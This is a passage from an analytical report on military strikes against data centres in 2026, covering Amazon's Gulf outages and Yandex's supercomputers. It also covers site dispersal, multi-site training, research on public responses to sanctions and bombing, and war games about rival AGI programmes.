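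The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons. Every programme in the Kreps and Fuhrmann study belonged to a state without them, as did Iran's in 2025 and 2026. American officials discussed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, but neither country went ahead. The closest exception came during the Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed by a wide margin. The record of bombed reactors is therefore a better guide to attacks on a smaller country's data centres than to a strike by the United States or China on the other.

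## Strikes on data centres in 2026

Strikes on data centres since March 2026 provide more direct evidence about attacks on AI compute than the bombing of reactors does. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes Iran's drone attack on Amazon's sites in the Gulf as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting such commercial data centres. By the end of October, attackers in two wars had hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Iran, Ukraine and Russia.

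### The attacks in order

- 1 March: Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a strike close to a third damaged it in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed all of this. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly likely that Iran chose the UAE sites deliberately, since its strikes elsewhere in the Gulf had been fairly precise.
- Early March: the United States and Israel attacked data centres in Tehran linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*. The non-profit group Holistic Resilience counted at least two, as Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* notes. It is unclear what the sites contained.
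- 6 April: an airstrike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The university confirmed the damage and blamed the United States and Israel.
- April: damage to a second Amazon site in Bahrain took the company's whole Bahrain region offline. Amazon confirmed the outage.
- 21 July: Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again, this time with missiles. Satellite images showed extensive damage, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report. Iranian state media claimed that the site was "destroyed", but Amazon declined to comment.
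- From mid-September: Russia attacked data centres in Kyiv and other places. Between 23 September and early October it damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.
- 8 to 18 October: Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. They then hit one belonging to Sber, the country's largest bank, and one belonging to the internet company VK, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Yandex confirmed the damage to its sites.

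These reports cover about 20 data centres. A count of separate attacks would be higher, because Iran struck Amazon in Bahrain more than once.

The damage is well established where the owner admitted it, because cloud companies have a commercial reason to play it down. The evidence for claims about what the sites did for the military is much weaker. *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes an expert who claims that one Kyiv data centre processed intelligence for strikes on Russia. Ukraine's foreign minister called the data centres civilian infrastructure that helps to deliver air-raid warnings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. They could both be right, because one data centre can serve military and civilian customers.

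### How a fire became an outage of more than six months

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each region into availability zones, which are separate clusters of one or more data centres. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over its work. The UAE region has three zones.

AWS at first expected a short interruption. On 1 March it wrote that "objects" had caused "fire and sparks" and a temporary power shutdown at one UAE site (w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*). Late on 2 March it still expected to need "at least a day" to restore power and connections in the damaged Bahrain zone (copy of the AWS status page in Pingoru, *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). Within hours it acknowledged the drones and warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage (Bloomberg Law, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers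 in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

The fires harmed far more equipment than the drones hit. The authorities cut the power, which also stopped undamaged machines, and the water used to put out the fires ruined more equipment. Amazon's notices and *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a September Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, both describe this sequence.

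The backup system then failed because Iran had disabled two of the three UAE zones at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements assume sites fail one at a time. The third zone kept running, but some of its services relied on systems in the other two. On 10 March engineers were still restoring parts of a database that AWS described as crucial to the recovery, according to updates relayed in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026).

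The loss of a second zone in Bahrain in April was worse, because it left customers unable to move or back up what remained there. On 6 May the database company MongoDB told its customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that they had no way to recover data held only in Bahrain.

On 15 September AWS wrote that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It promised an update on the UAE "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early 2027. The notice quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* also listed the third UAE zone as affected, although that zone had been working normally in March, and AWS did not explain the change.

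More than 130 computing services in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted in September, and AWS had restored only five in each. These figures count types of service, so they can't be used to work out how many servers survived. AWS had less reason to hurry once most of its customers had moved to other regions, and installing new machines while Iran was still attacking would have been risky. Six months is therefore a poor estimate of how long repairs would take at a site no longer under attack.

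### Sharif University and Iran's AI platform

The strike on Sharif is the only reported direct hit on a state-backed national AI platform. The claim that the platform ran there comes from Fars, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guard, as cited by the Turkish outlet Anews. Fars said the data centre also supported thousands of other digital services, and it reported no casualties.

In an open letter, the president of Sharif University of Technology (2026) wrote that the attack had destroyed servers, other critical digital infrastructure and research data collected over decades. He did not mention the AI platform, but he was appealing to foreign universities for support and had little reason to draw attention to anything with possible military uses. He also wrote that the United States and Israel had struck more than 30 educational institutions in five weeks, so the attackers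 may not have chosen Sharif for its AI work.

Neither Fars nor the university gave a number of AI chips, so the loss of compute is unknown. Iran had been gathering chips for a separate project, a national GPU farm. Vice-President Hossein Afshin said that the equipment had been bought and would be running by late September, apparently in 2025, according to Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*. If many of those chips were at Sharif, the strike could have set Iran's programme back considerably, because sanctions make replacements hard to buy. If the building mainly housed ordinary servers that gave users access to the platform, Iran could have moved the service elsewhere. The president promised that the university would rebuild, but this does not show that it has the means to do so.

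### Yandex's services and its supercomputers

Yandex had more AI work at risk than Amazon did in the Gulf. Its three supercomputers trained YandexGPT, Russia's leading language model. Two of them, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were at Sasovo and had a total of 2,688 Nvidia A100 chips, according to Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026). The third, Galushkin, had another 1,088 at Vladimir. More than 500 employees ran over 200,000 jobs a month on the three machines, according to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*.

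Reports conflict on whether the strikes damaged Yandex's three supercomputers. The independent Russian outlet T-Invariant claimed that soot had entered the server racks because Yandex cools its machines with outside air. It expected cleaning to take up to half a year and replacing damaged chips to take years, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026). Two weeks after the attacks, Yandex said that none of the supercomputers had been damaged and that it was moving all three to new sites, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026).

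Yandex knows the condition of its machines but has customers and shareholders to reassure. T-Invariant relied on outside specialists, who could explain how soot would damage the chips but could not inspect them. Satellite images published by Radio Free Europe show that drones hit five of the nine buildings at Vladimir and knocked out both parts of the site that held servers, but they don't show whether the chips inside still work. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business guessed that the company had lost half its computing power or more, but he no longer has inside knowledge.

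The uncertainty matters because Yandex is the clearest test so far of a strike on a programme already under export controls. Western sanctions stop it from legally buying new A100s, so under the formulas for lost compute, any chips it lost would cause a lasting delay. If Yandex is telling the truth, it lost only the weeks it took to move the machines. There is no public measure of any delay to its next model.

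The financial effects were easier to see. Yandex withdrew its forecast of about 20% revenue growth in 2026, according to the business site Inc. Russia (2026). Its shares fell by around 4% after the first attack, as Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* reported. The drop was small for a company about to lose the use of much of its infrastructure, but investors did not yet know about the later attacks.

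### How long recovery took

| Company | What had returned | Time after the first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex | 90% of cloud customers' data | 15 days |
| Yandex | Key services | About three weeks |
| Yandex | 99.99% of data in its file-storage service | Under eight weeks |
| Amazon, UAE | Five services, with more than 130 still disrupted | Over six months |
| Amazon, Bahrain | Five services, with 140 still disrupted | Over six months |

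Yandex's figures are self-reported, though customers would soon have contradicted a false claim that its main services were working. Its engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which normally takes months. They also had to reassemble racks of storage drives and rebuild damaged files from fragments. By December, customers could again reach more than 97% of their cloud data.

Yandex recovered faster than Amazon largely because it had prepared. It had already invested in spare capacity and equipment, so it did not expect to raise its capital spending after the attacks, according to the Russian technology outlet CNews (2026). The Russian government also helped it find additional sites. Amazon could send its Gulf customers to data centres in Europe or the United States, while Yandex had to restore most of its services inside Russia. Later drone attacks in October hit other companies, which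 gave Yandex time to work on its recovery.

These are mostly times for restoring a service somewhere else, so they are weak evidence of how long a wrecked hall takes to repair. The comparison suggests that a compute programme could be halted for anywhere from a few weeks to well over half a year. The halt would be shortest if the chips survive and another building with enough power and cooling is ready for them. The chips can be moved, but few countries keep enough spare power for a large training cluster.

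### What the attackers were trying to do

None of the attackers said it wanted to slow a rival's AI. Iran justified its July attack by calling Amazon a cloud provider for American military intelligence, and Russia made similar claims about sites in Kyiv. A senior official familiar with the Yandex operation told Politico that Ukrainians wanted to show Russians that "two can play this game", according to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*. It is uncertain whether the data centre was the intended target at Sasovo, because Yandex occupies part of a machine-tool works that supplies Russia's arms industry, but the later hits on Kaluga and Vladimir make an accident unlikely.

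RUSI analysts Jarnecki and Sylvia suggest three motives for Iran's first attack: to frighten off investors, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to make the war felt in daily life. Iran could achieve the first and third aims without destroying any AI chips. Jarnecki and Sylvia doubt that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings. UNIDIR found no public information on whether the sites were contributing to military operations.

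The targets were also very different from the AI projects that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is meant to threaten. Most were ordinary cloud sites that ran banking apps, shops and websites. The UAE and Bahrain hosted American forces but had not joined the attack on Iran, so much of the harm fell on companies in third countries. Yandex's three supercomputers were the most important AI machines in the path of an attack, but they use A100s, which have about a third of an H100's processing power. Together they equal roughly 1,200 H100s, about 0.2% of what xAI had at its two Memphis sites at the end of 2025.

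No one has attacked a leading AI power's main training cluster, so there is no precedent for how the United States or China would respond. The strikes on Amazon's data centres should be a better guide to physical damage, because fire, water and lost power would affect a training cluster in much the same way. AI sites tend to be larger, however, and to hold far more expensive equipment. A developer that loses its only large cluster may also have nowhere to continue a training run, whereas a cloud company can move a bank's website to another country within days.

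### Investment in the Gulf after the attacks

The Gulf states had planned to become the third centre of AI after the United States and China. Their largest project is a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that will need 5 gigawatts of power. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt site that OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate.

The UAE is considering spreading later phases across the country instead of building them all on one 26-square-kilometre site. The plan, which EnterpriseAM attributes to Reuters, is not final and would leave Stargate UAE where it is. Officials are also considering underground and blast-resistant buildings, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. If they go ahead, these changes would be a clear shift in strategy, similar to what Iraq did with its nuclear programme after Osirak. The UAE, however, is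 an American partner rather than the main enemy that Iran wanted to weaken.

OpenAI's intentions are less clear. It was expected to take a fifth of the campus, but in September it still had not signed a lease, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The Journal said the deal appeared to have stalled. The war, the price or doubts about demand could explain the delay, but OpenAI has not given a reason. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the region, warned against treating the war as the main reason for every success or failure there.

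Construction continued without broad stoppages on more than $100 billion of major AI sites already under way in the Gulf, and Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts were due by the end of 2026. Microsoft announced over $10 billion of Gulf technology spending up to 2030, but only $2 billion of it was new. In July the United States made it easier for the Emirati company G42 and American firms in the UAE to obtain advanced chips. However, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz delayed some hardware, according to DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026).

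Investors were more cautious about new projects. Pure Data Centre Group, a London-based developer, paused all its Middle East investments after an Iranian weapon damaged one of its sites, according to an interview with the company's chief executive relayed in reallyducksoup's *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026). Several other developers told Gok that their boards had become warier. Insurance costs rose sharply, and some insurers would not accept the risk.

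A company that has already spent billions on a half-built site would lose most of that money by leaving, so continued construction in 2026 is weak evidence that the attacks did no harm. Companies that have only plans lose little by waiting, so any lost investment would appear mainly as a lack of new sites towards the end of the decade. By then it will be hard to separate the war's effect from that of changes in demand for AI.

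Iran has continued to make threats. In March its Revolutionary Guard published lists of targets that included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sites. In the autumn the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" and warned governments and funds not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported on 30 November that Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had threatened American-linked data centres if Washington ordered new strikes.

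Rezaei's threat meets Schelling's conditions because it names an action to avoid and implies that the data centres are otherwise safe. Ghalibaf asked for much more, since a Gulf government that obeyed him would have to give up its partnership with the American companies its AI plans depend on. The UAE's ambassador in Washington responded to the difficulties of the war by promising that the country's commitments to the United States "remain firm". Public promises are easy to make, but the continued construction is consistent with this one.

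### What dispersal and hardening can protect

Dispersal protected all but about one in 20 customers of MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company, when a Russian attack destroyed its Kyiv data centre on 23 September. The company had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to a *Scientific American* article translated by Interfax-Ukraine. Russia could not attack those sites without attacking NATO members.

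Yandex had also spread its computing across several sites, but all five of its large data centres were within reach of Ukrainian drones, which hit three of them in four days. According to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, a person familiar with Yandex's systems told the Russian outlet The Bell that the company could absorb the loss of one site, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services. Resilience therefore depends more on how many sites an enemy can reach at once than on the total number of sites.

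A calculation shows the same thing for a 5-gigawatt project. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs at least $50 billion, mostly because of the chips, so the project would cost at least $250 billion. The calculation assumes that each attack has a 10% chance of destroying its target, a figure invented for illustration.

| Layout | Sites the enemy can attack | Average loss | Chance of losing everything |
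|---|---|---|---|
| One campus | 1 | $25 billion | 10% |
| Five sites | 1 | $5 billion | None |
| Five sites | All 5 | $25 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

If the enemy can attack every site, dispersal does not change the average loss, but it makes a total loss very unlikely, provided that the attacks succeed or fail independently. Iran launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE, so it could probably attack five sites. The table also overstates the danger to a single campus, because a small group of drones could not destroy 26 square kilometres of buildings. A campus is most vulnerable where many halls share a substation, a cooling system or a network connection.

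Dispersal probably adds little to the cost of the chips, which is the same anywhere, but the owner has to pay for more substations, fibre lines and guards, and each site needs its own protection from air attack. Operators can fairly cheaply put screens around generators and ventilation units, or hang nets to catch drones. Jamming is also cheap, but aviation law usually forbids it without permission, and some newer drones do not use a radio link. Interceptor systems and underground halls cost far more. G42 and the Saudi company Humain have both announced plans to harden their sites but have not given details.

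On 2 November Russian President Vladimir Putin signed a decree requiring commercial data-centre operators to reserve 10% of their capacity for approved services that must survive attacks and internet shutdowns. This capacity is unavailable for other uses even when there are no attacks. If the rule applied to AI chips, it would delay a programme growing 2.5-fold a year by about 1.4 months, the same delay as a strike that destroyed a tenth of its chips. An earlier decree, from August, lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose owners fail to protect it, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*.

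### Training one model at several sites

Finished models are easy to run at many separate sites, because each site can answer its own users. Training is harder to spread out because all the chips work on the same model. The usual method gives each site a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data. After each step, the sites exchange the changes they have calculated for the model, average them and start the next step from identical copies.

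Data centres that train a model together need very fast connections to exchange updates. If two sites train a model with a trillion parameters and the update to each parameter takes two bytes, each site has to send 2 terabytes after every step. This takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits a second. If a step takes 20 seconds of calculation and the chips wait during the exchange, training takes 8% longer. With a link a tenth as fast, the exchange takes 16 seconds and training takes 80% longer. Distance within one country hardly matters, since a signal crosses 500 kilometres of fibre in about 2.5 milliseconds.

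Developers can also have the two sites exchange changes less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, even the slower link adds less than 1% to the training time. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so they may improve less for the same amount of computation. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that eight groups of processors could train a small language model about as well as usual while communicating 500 times less. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. Both models were far smaller than the leading ones, so the effect on training at full scale is less certain.

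Large companies have already trained models across several sites linked by fast connections. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its biggest model, across multiple data centres. Google owned the network between them. A country under export controls might struggle to build a comparable network, because the fastest optical equipment also comes from a small number of suppliers.

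A training run spread over two sites would survive the loss of either one, because the remaining site would have a complete copy of the model and could continue at half speed. An attacker could cut the fibre between the sites, but each could keep training alone until engineers repaired the cable, which usually takes much less time than replacing a burnt-out hall.

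## Surveys, experiments and war games: whether pressure strengthens resolve

Repairs, spare sites and fast networks cost money, so a programme's ability to withstand attack depends partly on whether its government keeps paying. Public anger at the attacker, public support for the programme and the government's willingness to pay for it can change independently, but predictions that pressure will strengthen a rival's resolve often conflate them. A Chinese citizen may resent American chip controls and still want the state to spend its money on hospitals. A government may also spend heavily on data centres that most of its citizens have never thought about.

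### Rallies around a leader

Political scientists call a jump in support for a leader during an international crisis a rally effect. In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51% to 86% within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 37% of Ukrainians trusted President Volodymyr Zelensky shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and 90% did in May.

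Both rallies followed attacks that killed many people in public view, whereas a ban on chip sales kills nobody and few people handle AI chips. Rallies also fade. Bush's approval was back to about 60% by early 2003, while a new chip factory takes four to five years. A rally may give a leader more freedom to spend, but it does not show that the public wants the money spent on AI.

### Experiments on economic pressure

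In a survey experiment, researchers give some randomly chosen respondents a piece of information and compare their answers with everyone else's. Timothy Frye's *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* (2019) used two surveys in Russia to test whether sanctions rally people around their government. One, in November 2016, had a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Do Economic Sanctions Cause Rally Around Flag*.

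Frye found that information about sanctions lowered support for those who had imposed them but did not raise support for the Russian government, and some groups turned against the government. Respondents reacted more strongly to the reason for the sanctions, Russia's annexation of Crimea, which was extremely popular. The Center on Global Energy Policy reports that support averaged 3.71 among people reminded of Crimea and 3.59 among those reminded only of American sanctions, a small difference but probably not due to chance. A government may therefore gain most from foreign pressure when its public already likes the policy under attack.

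Later polls in Russia suggest that hardship matters too. In *Western Sanctions Have Largely Spared Ordinary Russians*, El Baz, Smeltz and colleagues found that most Russians reported little effect from the much heavier sanctions that followed the 2022 invasion, and that most still supported the war. In *Few Russians Are Anxious about Western Sanctions*, Sullivan, Smeltz and colleagues found that those who felt an economic pinch were more likely to favour peace negotiations. Hardship may have changed their minds, or people who already disliked the war may have been more willing to complain about prices.

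Evidence from Israel points more clearly to a backlash. Grossman, Manekin and Margalit, in *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (2018), studied reactions to the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The decision increased hostility to Europe and support for hardline policies, even though labelling is very mild pressure. In their experiment, which varied the type of sanction and who imposed it, Israelis became more willing to make concessions only when they imagined a complete boycott by a key ally. This is close to what Drezner's theory predicts, and it suggests that American pressure on China, which is not an ally, would persuade few Chinese people to support concessions.

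Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020), in *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, surveyed Chinese internet users about American pressure over the value of China's currency to test why a threat might backfire. A threat could change people's material interests, stir their national identity, or give them information about who gains and loses from the policy. The results favoured the third explanation. People apparently reason that if the United States wants a change so badly, the change must be good for America and bad for China. An export control could have a similar effect, because a government that bans the sale of a chip reveals how valuable it thinks the chip is.

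Steinberg and Tan (2022) ran the largest experiments on China, reported in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*. In each of three surveys, they questioned about 3,000 internet users and reminded some of them that the United States had raised tariffs and other trade barriers. The table shows the share who then wanted China to raise its own barriers.

| Survey | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
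|---|---|---|
| April 2019, during a trade truce | 13% | 26% |
| July–August 2019, after the truce collapsed | 53% | 68% |
| April–May 2021, under President Biden | 52% | 70% |

The reminder raised the share wanting higher barriers by 13 to 18 percentage points in each survey. The share rose much more between the first two surveys, quadrupling even among people who got no reminder. In those months Washington raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods and put Huawei on the Entity List. Steinberg and Tan adjusted for differences in age, income and similar traits, but acknowledge that respondents to the two surveys may have differed in ways they could not measure.

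The effect came mostly from a turn against open trade with any country, and only in small part from a wish to punish the United States. In two parallel experiments on high technology, reminders of American restrictions made respondents much less likely to favour technological cooperation with foreign firms. If opinion on chips works the same way, American controls could also make Chinese people warier of Dutch or Japanese suppliers. But respondents lose nothing by refusing foreign partners, and Steinberg and Tan did not ask them to choose between chip factories and lower taxes.

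State propaganda does not seem to explain the results. Coverage in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, differed greatly between the three periods, yet the reminder had a similar effect in each. People who followed the news closely did not consistently react more strongly than others.

### Chinese opinion on the chip controls

A survey by the Carter Center and Emory University asked directly about the controls. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, report the answers of 2,506 adults, questioned between late October 2025 and 1 January 2026. Asked how China should respond to continued American restrictions on chips, they preferred:

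- limits on rare-earth exports: 40%
- more investment in China's semiconductor industry: 35%
- getting around the restrictions through third countries: 21%
- negotiation with the United States: 4%

Zeller and colleagues read the first result as a sign of frustration, since more people would rather hurt America than build up China. Respondents may also have had practical reasons, because rare-earth limits had just helped to win a truce, while a new chip industry takes years to build. The ranking also depends on how the survey divided the options: 56% chose either investment or evasion, both of which would bring China more chips.

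Almost no respondents supported negotiation, but this doesn't mean the public wants a long conflict. In the same survey, 57% expected a balanced trade agreement with low tariffs on both sides, and only 5% thought China rather than the United States would make great concessions. If the United States started a new trade war, 62% wanted Beijing to retaliate even if that hurt China's economy.

Some people who are angry at the United States also want to cooperate with it. Of the same respondents, 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's security, but the Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) lists technological innovation among the areas where they saw the most mutual interest. In another poll, 61% wanted China to combine cooperation with containment, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*.

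Fewer surveys ask about sacrifices people have actually made. Morning Consult's *Chinese Consumers Aren't Gung Ho About the U.S. Trade War* (2025) reports that, in a September 2025 survey of about 1,200 Chinese adults, 57% said they were buying fewer American products because of the trade war, and 58% supported keeping China's tariffs on American goods. Switching brands is a small sacrifice, though, and some respondents may have claimed to do it because it sounded patriotic.

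Respondents in China may also hide what they think. Truex (2025) judges in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* that surveys probably exaggerate support for the government. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick tested this in a 2024 study by asking people how many statements on a list they agreed with, without asking which ones. Direct questions had put support for the Communist Party above 90%, but the lists put it between 50% and 70%.

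This problem affects the poll on chips more than the experiments. If everyone exaggerates their patriotism by the same amount, the exaggeration cancels out when researchers compare two randomly chosen groups. It would not cancel out if a reminder of American hostility also made people more careful about what they said.

The poll is also becoming dated. President Trump allowed H200 sales while it was being conducted, and The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) notes that it ended before the United States attacked Iran. The November 2026 rule on rented chips came even later.

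### Morale and output under bombing

The US Strategic Bombing Survey asked civilians how bombing had affected them, interviewing more than 3,700 Germans in the summer of 1945 and about 3,000 Japanese that winter.

Bombing lowered morale in both Germany and Japan. Germans in bombed towns were more fearful, more tired of the war and less confident in their leaders than those in unbombed towns. The heaviest bombing lowered morale little more than moderate bombing did. In Japan, the share of people who thought defeat likely rose from about 2% in June 1944 to 19% in March 1945 and 68% just before the surrender. By then 64% felt personally unable to go on, and more of them blamed air attacks than any other cause.

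German arms production did not follow morale, and roughly tripled between early 1942 and July 1944 while the bombing grew much heavier. It fell sharply only after Allied bombers had wrecked railways and fuel plants. The survey concluded that Germans kept working efficiently as long as they had the physical means, and attributed this partly to the power of a police state. The rise in output doesn't show that bombing made people work harder, because German industry had much slack at the start of the period and was reorganising.

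In Japan, the share of working hours lost to absence, illness, air-raid alerts and idle machinery rose from 20% in 1944 to over 40% in July 1945. Hunger, ruined housing and a shortage of materials would have caused much of this loss whatever people felt about the war.

These interviews may be unreliable because the occupying powers had just won, and people who had once believed in victory had reasons to deny it. The production figures do not depend on memory, and they are more useful for AI because a government that kept its engineers, chips and electricity could continue its programme even if bombing demoralised the public. However, an AI developer depends on a few thousand specialists who, unlike most German factory workers, may be able to find work abroad.

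### Reactions to cyberattacks

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider compared the American public's responses to cyberattacks and physical attacks in an experiment published in 2019 in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they judged the damage to be similar. The researchers concluded that support for retaliation depends on the means of attack as well as the harm.

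Much of this restraint seems to disappear when attacks kill people. In 2022 Ryan Shandler and colleagues reported an experiment in which 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel watched fictional television news reports about attacks on infrastructure. Cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation only when they were deadly. Anger explained the reaction better than fear did.

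Corrupting a training run would kill nobody, so this evidence suggests it would cause less public anger than a missile that wrecked the same data centre. But none of these respondents were Chinese, and none of the attacks targeted AI.

Players in more detailed war games also disagree. The Republic of Agora (2025) published an account of games in which one cyberattack poisoned thousands of people through a Chicago water plant, probably to distract the United States from an invasion of Taiwan, and another breached the Hoover Dam. When researchers asked at the end whether the United States was at war, the players disagreed, even though the dam attack had killed thousands and American intelligence was confident that Iran was responsible.

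### From public opinion to government spending

Chinese leaders pay some attention to public opinion. Steinberg and Tan note that in 2018 the government invited the public to comment on how it should respond to American tariffs, then justified its retaliation by saying the public supported it. It might have retaliated anyway, since moderates and hardliners in the Chinese elite agreed that it should.

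Governments can also satisfy the public with tough words alone. In experiments published in 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe asked Chinese respondents about territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved when the government explicitly threatened force and then did nothing, but approved of vague threats even when no action followed. An official who promises self-reliance, or promises to rebuild a bombed computing centre as the president of Sharif University did, may gain support before spending anything.

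Xi Jinping said in 2018 that protectionism was "forcing us to adopt a self-reliant approach", although Beijing had set self-sufficiency targets before then. The growth of the state's chip funds is more direct evidence of willingness to pay than an opinion poll.

### War games about a rival's AI project

In war games, participants make the decisions a government would face. The RAND Corporation has run 52 sessions on nine hypothetical crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Rich Girven of RAND describes two-hour exercises with policymakers, researchers and people from industry.

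The scenario closest to the question is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Players advised the American president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company claimed to have already reached AGI and asked for government support.

Players often wanted to speed up American AI by investing more, loosening energy rules or giving developers access to government data. How far they would go against China depended on what they already believed. Those who worried more about falling behind than about dangers from AI itself favoured countering China's progress or accelerating America's, while those who stressed the dangers were ready to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would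 gain a lasting advantage wanted the most aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

The number of players who recommended sabotage therefore mostly reflects who was invited. The exercise also can't show how China would respond to an attack, because everyone played the American side.

Intelligence Rising, an older game, includes both sides. Its players typically form four teams representing governments and technology companies, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran the game 43 times over four years. It reports that races between the teams were destabilising, and that supply chain disruptions slowed AI progress without stopping it. The supply chain result depends on rules the designers wrote,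 so it is not independent evidence of delay.

Axios reports that in war games, governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), citing Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes a war game in which runners-up "regularly" entered direct military conflict. A reader cannot tell from "sometimes" or "regularly" whether this happened in five games or thirty.

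Even an exact count from so few games would leave a wide margin of error. If players had launched no strikes in six independent games, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true strike rate would be 39%. With no strikes in 43 games, the limit would be about 7%. Real games are less informative because they are not fully independent, since the same organisers run them and many players come from similar backgrounds.

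Players also lose no voters, soldiers or cities if a strike goes wrong, and they can spend $200 billion without raising taxes. That probably makes them bolder than real leaders, although players who know that experts are watching may act more cautiously. The games are short and have a fixed length, so players have little reason to choose a measure, such as an export control, that would take effect after the game ends.

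The games are more useful for finding problems that planners have overlooked. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, in which players had to advise the president after an attack without being certain who was responsible. Over four runs, they favoured different responses depending on whom they suspected, and some of those responses were incompatible. A government that finds its AI training sabotaged could face the same difficulty and might punish an uninvolved country.
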